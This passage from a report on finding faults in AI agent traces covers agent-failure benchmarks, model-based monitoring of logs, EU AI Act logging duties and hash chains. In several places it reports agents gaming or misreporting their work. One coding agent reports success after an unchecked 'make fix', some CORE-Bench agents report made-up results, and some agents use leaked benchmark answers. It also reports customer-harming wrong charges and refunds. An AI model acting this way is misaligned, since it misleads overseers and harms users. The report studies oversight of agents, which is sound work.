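Even experts with the full log can disagree about which step caused a failure, because they have to judge whether the run could still have recovered. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) dispute one of Who&When's labels. The coordinator in that run recovered from the marked mistake by switching from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent. They argue that the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. A model that picked the later step would be marked wrong on Who&When.

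The coding agent in this report's example worked alone, so naming the agent at fault is trivial, but naming the step is less obvious. The agent requested "make fix" without checking what it did (span 4), ran the test without looking at which files had changed (span 6), and then reported success (span 8). Correcting either span 4 or span 6 could have prevented the failure, and Who&When's rule selects the earlier one, span 4. But every run in Who&When is a known failure, while the example's trace ends with a passing test, so a reader would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

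An approximate answer can still save time if the log is long. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any step within five of the right one, the method of reading the whole log at once scored 43% on the Magentic-One runs, up from about 4% when only the exact step counted. A person would then have 11 steps to read in a 100-step log, but nearly all the steps in a 10-step log.

### Results from 2026

Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs, including some from Who&When. They used nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing information and misunderstanding the user's goal. Three people independently labelled 30 of the runs, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Annotating each run took 20 to 24 minutes on average, and the total was 62.5 hours.

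Their tool, AgentRx, gives a model evidence before asking it to find the fault. It derives rules from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far, then checks each step against them. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx counted the options in the tool's response and recorded that the numbers didn't match. After the checks, a second model call uses the run and the list of broken rules to identify the first unrecoverable step.

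With OpenAI's GPT-5, the percentage of runs in which the model named exactly the right step was:

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Model alone | Best AgentRx result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (cloud-service incidents) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Samples from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

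The high score on Flash is due in large part to its short runs, since even a random guess among three steps would often be right. AgentRx's improvement is only one run on Flash and fewer than two on Magentic-One. The gain of five runs on τ-bench is more convincing. Agents also remain easier to identify than steps. AgentRx named the right agent in 71% of the Magentic-One runs, about twice its score for steps.

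The model sometimes made the wrong diagnosis because of the evidence AgentRx supplied. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. Long after that mistake, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. AgentRx's evidence highlighted the block, and the model blamed the filter.

Other results depend on what counts as a success. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the best method named the critical step or one of the three before it in 50.2% of runs, and came within five steps on either side in 72.8%. Asking the same model 40 times and taking a majority vote used slightly more tokens, but named the exact step in only 29.6% of runs. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to find the faulty step. It was right 82% of the time on tasks from unfamiliar benchmarks, but only 49.0% of the time on runs from unfamiliar agent frameworks, where always choosing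 the last step would have scored 49.4%. A company with its own harness should therefore test such a tool on its own traces before relying on it.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar comparison on TRAIL. GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of traces but never identified the exact step. Always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the coding traces. GPT-4o is old, so this isn't good evidence about current models, but it shows why a model's score should be compared with that of a simple guess.

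*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) addresses two of these problems with a benchmark called Traverse. Traverse includes runs with no mistakes, so a model has to recognise a clean run as well as find the first error in a bad one. The position of the errors also varies, so always guessing the same place doesn't work.

The way researchers select traces may make real traces look easier to diagnose than they are. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 1,890 of 2,790 runs but kept only 1,000 for its test. It required every error to be verifiable from the trace, partly because real logs can have missing records or incomplete tool outputs. *CodeTracer* (2026) also selected coding runs with enough evidence in the trace. Selecting traces this way makes the scoring fair but excludes cases like the example, in which the decisive evidence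 is a file change that the trace doesn't record.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contained

TRAIL and Who&When test whether a model can find errors that people have already marked. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for behaviour that nobody had marked. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

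They inspected 2,184 of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for a described behaviour. The logs came from four benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), CORE-Bench (reproducing published research), SciCode (scientific programming) and TAU-bench (airline customer service). The inspection had four steps:

1. The researchers removed redundant records and uploaded the transcripts.
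2. They wrote a question for each behaviour of interest, such as whether the agent had checked its answer against a second source.
3. They tried the question on transcripts and refined it, usually into a series of yes-or-no decisions.
4. GPT-5 applied the final version to the transcripts and flagged the matches.

The questions covered broken instructions, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and cheating or shortcuts.

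Some agents avoided the work the benchmarks were meant to measure. CORE-Bench asks an agent to run a paper's code and report the results. One agent couldn't get the code to run, so it reported made-up values. Another guessed the results from what it already knew about the methods. On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, though some did not use them.

Other agents made mistakes that would have cost a real customer money. One charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 instead of $100. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish these from harmless failures, because an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both get zero.

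The inspection also revealed that the file of worked examples supplied with the official TAU-bench agent included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the scores. The wrong charge and refund also come from this agent, so they show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

To verify the flags, people read a sample of flagged runs for three of the questions:

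| Benchmark | Behaviour | Runs checked | Flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Checking of results | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench | Broken instructions | 36 | 94% |

These results are good, but they cover only two of the six kinds of behaviour. The researchers give examples of shortcuts but don't report how often those flags were correct. On one AssistantBench question, they found a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-5's answers and those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. This shows that the flags don't depend heavily on one model, but both models could miss the same things.

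Nobody measured how many cases GPT-5 missed. Kapoor and colleagues explain that false alarms are much easier to check, because confirming that a behaviour is absent can mean reading a long transcript in full. One solution is to read a random sample of unflagged runs. If 100 of them contained no shortcuts, the true rate among unflagged runs could still be about 3%, or 60 missed cases in every 2,000. Reading those 100 runs at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours, and the sample would still only cover behaviours that someone had thought to ask about.

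Flags can also suggest false causes. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged obstacles such as browser crashes in 56% of failed runs but only 2% of successful ones. But the question about obstacles applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, which could hardly have succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether removing an obstacle would have saved a run or merely exposed the next problem. To find out, they would have to restore the agent and its environment to the point where the obstacle appeared and rerun the agent from there.

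### How long a trace takes to read

A rough estimate shows why researchers use models for this work. It assumes that a token is three-quarters of a word and that a person reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose. Code and tool output are usually slower to read. The last column gives the time annotators took on average, excluding TRAIL's verification rounds:

| Log | Average tokens | Time to read every word | Time annotators took |
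|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench run in AgentRx | 4,889 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Magentic-One run in AgentRx | 16,484 | 52 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GAIA trace in TRAIL | 286,850 | 15 hours | 30 minutes |
| Coding trace in TRAIL | 616,920 | 32 hours | 40 minutes |

The annotators can't have read every word of the longer logs, because getting through an average coding trace in 40 minutes would mean reading more than 11,000 words a minute. Much of a raw trace is repeated conversation history and formatting, which a reader can safely skip. But the expert labels in these benchmarks also depend on what the annotators chose to skip, and the annotators may have missed errors.

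Even with the repetition removed, the 200,000 tokens left from the earlier run of 200 model calls would take more than 10 hours to read.

Reading all the logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at the same speed would take about 130,000 hours, or 72 years of full-time work. Spending 30 minutes on each run would still take six years. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens at the time, so having it read all the logs once would have cost about $3,100, plus the charge for its answers.

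### People reading with and without a tool

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries help people find faults. Their tool, also called DiLLS, uses a language model to summarise a run as plans, actions and individual operations, with links to the original log. They recruited 12 people who had developed multi-agent systems, mostly for research, and chose four Magentic-One runs that had given wrong answers to GAIA questions. Each participant examined one run with the ordinary chronological log and another with DiLLS, and had 20 minutes for each.

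| Result | Ordinary log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures reported | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three readers of a run reported | 20% | 58% |

Both the number of failures and the confidence rose by a statistically significant amount. DiLLS helped most with faults that involve distant parts of a log, such as an agent skipping a step in its plan. One participant said comparing those parts in the ordinary log required constant scrolling back and forth.

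However, Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct answers. They asked participants for evidence of each failure but didn't measure how many of the reported failures were real. Participants may have agreed more because more of them found the true faults, or because DiLLS labelled the same actions as failed for everyone and they repeated those labels. If some of the labels were wrong, the rise in confidence would be a disadvantage.

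Participants also knew that every run had failed. So did the six people in the first part of the study in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), who used the debugging tool AGDebugger to describe the errors in two failed runs. A fairer test of everyday monitoring would mix successful and failed runs, include known faults, and count both missed faults and false alarms.

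### Letting a model read first

The main reason to have a model read traces first is volume. Most traces from a busy service will otherwise go unread, so even a model that misses half the faults would find some that nobody else would. The TAU-bench leak, for example, went unnoticed through a full set of runs, and once the inspection had pointed to it, the researchers could confirm it by opening one file.

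One objection is that someone then has to check the model, and a summary saves no time if that person has to read the whole trace to trust it. *TraceSIR* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports on agent traces, acknowledges that the quality of the reports depends on the underlying models, particularly for complex coding tasks.

This objection is weak when the accusation is specific. Checking that an agent charged $2,010 takes a minute if the report names the span. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026) describes a tool that makes such checks easy by numbering every line of a transcript and producing shorter versions in which each tool call links to the original lines. Fixed rules generate these versions, so a language model can't introduce mistakes into them. When models used the tool to learn from past runs, they needed a half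 to two-thirds fewer tokens, and the agents they advised completed 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points more tasks. The experiment didn't test human readers.

Even this full transcript, which Zhang and Agrawala call lossless, omits records that the tool treats as having no conversational content, including API errors and snapshots of file history. Either could matter to an investigator, so an organisation should keep the raw log as well.

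The objection is much stronger when a model reports that nothing went wrong, because there is no line in the trace to link to as evidence, and checking the report properly means reading the trace. Checking random samples can show roughly how often the model misses a fault, but not whether it missed one in a particular run. If a run deleted a customer's data or moved a large sum of money, a person should read the relevant steps whatever the model reports. A measured error rate may be enough for routine runs. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that claims based on agent logs need their own validation.

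In the example, a model might summarise the run as "The agent ran the project's fix command, and the test now passes." Every part is true, and the summary's links would lead to accurate spans. A more useful summary would include the fact that the agent never checked what "make fix" does, and a suggestion to compare expected_report.txt before and after the run. A person would still have to look outside the trace, but they would know which file to open.

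## The EU AI Act's logging duty and tamper-evident traces

Companies have so far recorded agent runs mainly to find faults. From December 2027, the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, will also require logs from "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or identify them remotely from their faces. A coding agent that repairs tests probably isn't high-risk. But a bank could use the same loop to build a loan agent, in which a model reads an application, calls a credit-check tool and recommends a decision. Its traces would have the same gaps as the coding agent's.

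### What the Act requires

According to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitoring the system after its release, which is the provider's job
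- monitoring the system in operation, which is the deployer's job

The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both.

Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant.

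Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change that period. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control.

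It isn't obvious who controls a log on a hosted service. If the bank used the OpenAI Agents SDK with its default settings, its traces would go to OpenAI. The bank could avoid the question by keeping its own copy.

Default retention periods can also be shorter than the six-month minimum. Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days, and LangSmith's hosted service falls slightly short at 180 days, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. IAPP adds that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

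Keeping logs for six months may not be enough in a dispute. The 2026 amendments to the Act let the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to check their compliance.

### When the duty starts

The duty for the first group of systems would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are:

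| High-risk systems | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the bank puts its loan agent into service in November 2027, it can keep running that design without meeting the logging duty. Replacing the model might end the exemption, but the amendment doesn't define which changes count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

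### Two unfinished standards

The Act leaves most technical details to standards, and delays in preparing them were one reason for the postponement. Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers AI system logs in general. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and has an annex that links its clauses to the Act.

Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies review it. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the European edition's publication date, less than six months before the duty begins.

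CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, can now publish an AI standard without the usual final vote if the enquiry is positive (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Another standard for the Act, on quality management, is further along. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026).

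According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gains legal effect only after the Commission reviews it, is satisfied with it, and has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding requirements. Until then, a vendor can claim that its product follows a draft, but authorities won't presume compliance on that basis.

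The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 counts observability platforms as logging components and requires logs to represent events accurately. Providers must also document how they choose which events to log and how the system responds to failures such as full log memory. A provider using OpenTelemetry would therefore need to document the tool's default behaviour of dropping spans when the queue is full.

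### A default trace compared with Article 12

Suppose the bank records its loan agent with OpenTelemetry's default settings, and so without any text. The trace compares with the Act as follows:

| Requirement | What the default trace provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording | Spans for every instrumented operation | Met for those operations |
| Recording over the system's lifetime | Nothing, since this depends on the bank keeping its tracing in working order | Outside the trace |
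| Identifying risks | Errors, delays and reasons for stopping, but not the application, credit result or recommendation | Partly met |
| Identifying substantial modifications | The responding model and perhaps the agent's version, but not changes to its instructions | Partly met |
| Monitoring after release | Error rates and running times, but not whether the recommendations were sound | Partly met |
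| Monitoring by the deployer | The same data, without any record of a person's review | Depends on what the provider's instructions tell the deployer to monitor |
| Keeping logs for at least six months | Nothing, since the storage system controls retention | Outside the trace |

For remote biometric identification, the default trace would not meet the Act's logging duty. The root span's start and end times could show the period of use, but the bank's developers would have to add the other three required items.

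The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends logging each time the model runs. Among the log's uses, it lists finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and detecting drift, a gradual change in the data or results. The loan agent's trace lacks the inputs, so it supports neither use very well.

However, Article 12 mentions input data only for biometric matches, so it's hard to argue that the article requires every provider to keep complete prompts. The bank could instead record a few fields for each application, such as the credit score, the recommendation and the main reason for it. These would reveal far more about risk than token counts and contain less personal data than the whole conversation.

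*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that even logs with inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. This is persuasive as engineering advice. If a loan officer approves 200 recommendations in ten minutes, the approvals are poor evidence of oversight, and a log of model calls wouldn't show the problem. The argument is less certain as a reading of the law, because the Act explicitly requires the names of human reviewers for biometric systems, and Article 12 has no similar rule for other systems.

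It is also unclear how these duties apply to sampling. Articles 19 and 26 cover logs that a system has generated, so there is arguably no log to keep if the bank's software decides before a run starts not to record it. If a collector discards a finished trace, however, the system had already generated a log. In either case, a bank that keeps 5% of its traces would struggle to show that it can identify risky situations.

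Even if the text were recorded, the trace could still be incomplete. If the loan agent's credit-check tool also changed a customer's stored income, the trace might omit that change, as it omitted the overwritten file in the example run. The change would be relevant to risk under any sensible reading of Article 12.

### Logged text and personal data

A loan application contains a name, address and income, and perhaps an explanation that mentions an illness or a divorce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The more text the bank keeps for investigations, the harder it is to meet those requirements.

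The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR. Article 19 makes an exception to the six-month minimum where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a deletion request for data it must keep by law. But Article 12 doesn't require full prompts, so the right to refuse may cover only the parts of the log needed for Article 12's purposes. The bank should therefore be able to explain why it keeps each type of data.

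The draft standards follow a similar approach. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), logs should include user identifiers only where privacy rules permit, and organisations should store data long term only if they need it for legal or regulatory purposes. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 also describes de-identification, the removal or alteration of data so that it no longer identifies anyone.

The bank can store the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, and put only its hash in the trace (64 characters with SHA-256). It can then delete the text later without altering the trace.

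A plain hash can still reveal short or predictable text. If a field contains either "approved" or "declined", anyone can hash both words and see which matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it, storing that value with the text, and deleting both together. Once the random value is deleted, guessing the text is no longer practical.

### A hash chain over three records

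Article 12 requires systems to record events but doesn't require anyone to protect the records from later changes. A company could therefore comply using an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit. The law instead deters such changes by allowing fines for companies that give the AI Office incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, but a fine depends on someone discovering the change.

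The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to identify what protection their logs need. It lists checking for tampering only as a step that logging "can" include, and in ISO standards "can" indicates a possibility rather than a requirement. The European draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause on log protection among its implementation requirements.

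Hash chains make a log tamper-evident, which means they help people detect changes but don't prevent them. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ*₋₁ followed by record *i*)

The three tool calls from the example run could form a chain. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters, and the chain starts from 0000:

```
record                           calculated from      hash
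1  read test_report.py           0000 and record 1    3fa9
2  run "make fix": "Done."       3fa9 and record 2    c27e
3  run the test: "1 passed"      c27e and record 3    81d4
```

Suppose someone later changes "make fix" in record 2 to "make format", a command that sounds harmless. A reader who recalculates the hashes will find a mismatch, unless the editor also replaces all the later hashes:

| What the editor changes | What the reader finds |
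|---|---|
| Record 2 | Record 2 now gives 5b06, but its stored hash is c27e |
| Record 2 and its hash | Record 3 now gives e913, but its stored hash is 81d4 |
| Record 2 and both later hashes | The chain is consistent, but it ends in e913 instead of 81d4 |

In the last case, the reader can detect the change only if they have a copy of 81d4 from somewhere the editor couldn't reach. SHA-256 is a public method, so anyone who can edit the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain.

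Deleting record 3 is even easier, because the first two records and their hashes remain valid and nothing in them indicates that a third existed. A reader who has the latest hash, 81d4, will notice that the chain now ends in c27e. Without 81d4, they can't distinguish the shortened log from a run that stopped after "make fix".

A hash chain protects a log's fidelity after the software writes it, but it can't detect a record that was false when written. If a faulty harness had recorded "make format" while running "make fix", it would have calculated a valid hash for the false record. A hash chain also can't detect events that were never recorded, so it doesn't improve coverage. No record mentions the overwriting of expected_report.txt, and the chain is still valid.

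### Outside copies and signatures

The bank could send its latest hash to an auditor once an hour. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hourly hashes for 184 days would total about 141 KB. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about customers. But someone at the bank could still change records from the current hour before sending the next hash, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

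A digital signature can show who produced a hash. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the private key is on the same machine as the agent, an administrator or a compromised agent may be able to sign a false log. A separate service could hold the key, but it would still sign any false records it received.

The bank must also choose where in the pipeline to calculate the hashes. If it calculates them inside the agent's process, the chain can also reveal changes made on the way to storage. But legitimate changes, such as a filter removing a password or a backend shortening a long prompt, will look like tampering. If the backend calculates the hashes, the chain will be valid but won't show what was lost before the data arrived. The bank could keep both chains and have the collector record each change it makes.

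A separate chain for each run wouldn't reveal the deletion of an entire run. To detect that, the bank would need to link the runs too, for example by adding each run's final hash to a second chain.

Few agent tracing products advertise such a chain. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026) lists 13 tools, and only the entry for Agentmetry, which records coding agents' tool calls, mentions one. The index had not yet tested Agentmetry in its own lab.

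### Traccia

*TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, July 2026) describes a platform that turns OpenTelemetry traces into evidence for the AI Act. Like the platforms described earlier, Traccia records from inside the agent's program by wrapping client libraries and any functions that developers mark.

Traccia then adds information for auditors. It calculates SHA-256 hashes of inputs and outputs, and labels records with the articles of the Act they relate to. It also looks for guardrails, such as a filter for malicious prompts, and reports model calls that appear to have none. Compliance staff can review traces and record incidents in a separate part of the platform. Traccia exports the results as an "evidence package", a single file with its own hash.

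Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loan assistant. Before calling the model, the assistant checks the request for attempts to manipulate it and replaces personal data such as email addresses with placeholders. Traccia records the model call, and a person reviews the trace. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it isn't an experiment. The paper makes strong claims with little evidence:

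| Claim | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| The hashes make any modification evident | A description of the hashes, but no test with altered records |
| The compliance documents form a "tamperproof" chain | No description of links between hashes, signatures or outside copies |
| Traccia detects missing guardrails | A description of the method, but no error rates |
| Tracing doesn't affect the application's performance | No timing measurements |
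| The evidence has no gaps | One illustrative loan example |

The word "tamperproof" is the least justified. A hash stored beside its record reveals a change only if the person who changed the record didn't also update the hash. A recipient who got the hash of an evidence package separately can use it to detect later edits to the file, but not to tell whether the company left out an unfavourable trace before creating the package.

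Hashing the output before removing sensitive data may also cause false alarms. In the loan example, Traccia hashes the output and then removes sensitive data before export. If removing the data changes the output, the stored text will no longer match its hash, just as if someone had tampered with it.

The paper also compares Traccia with eight other platforms by listing features rather than taking measurements, and some of the comparisons are doubtful. For example, Naik and colleagues describe OpenTelemetry as a secondary channel for Langfuse, although Langfuse built its SDK on OpenTelemetry.

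Labelling a span "Article 12" makes it easier to find but doesn't show that the system meets Article 12. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that Traccia can't provide legal conformity or replace a company's compliance work. Retention is part of that work. Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, but keeps reviews and incident reports separately. A bank would have to check that its plan keeps traces for at least six months, because Traccia could otherwise delete a trace too early and keep only the signed-off review.
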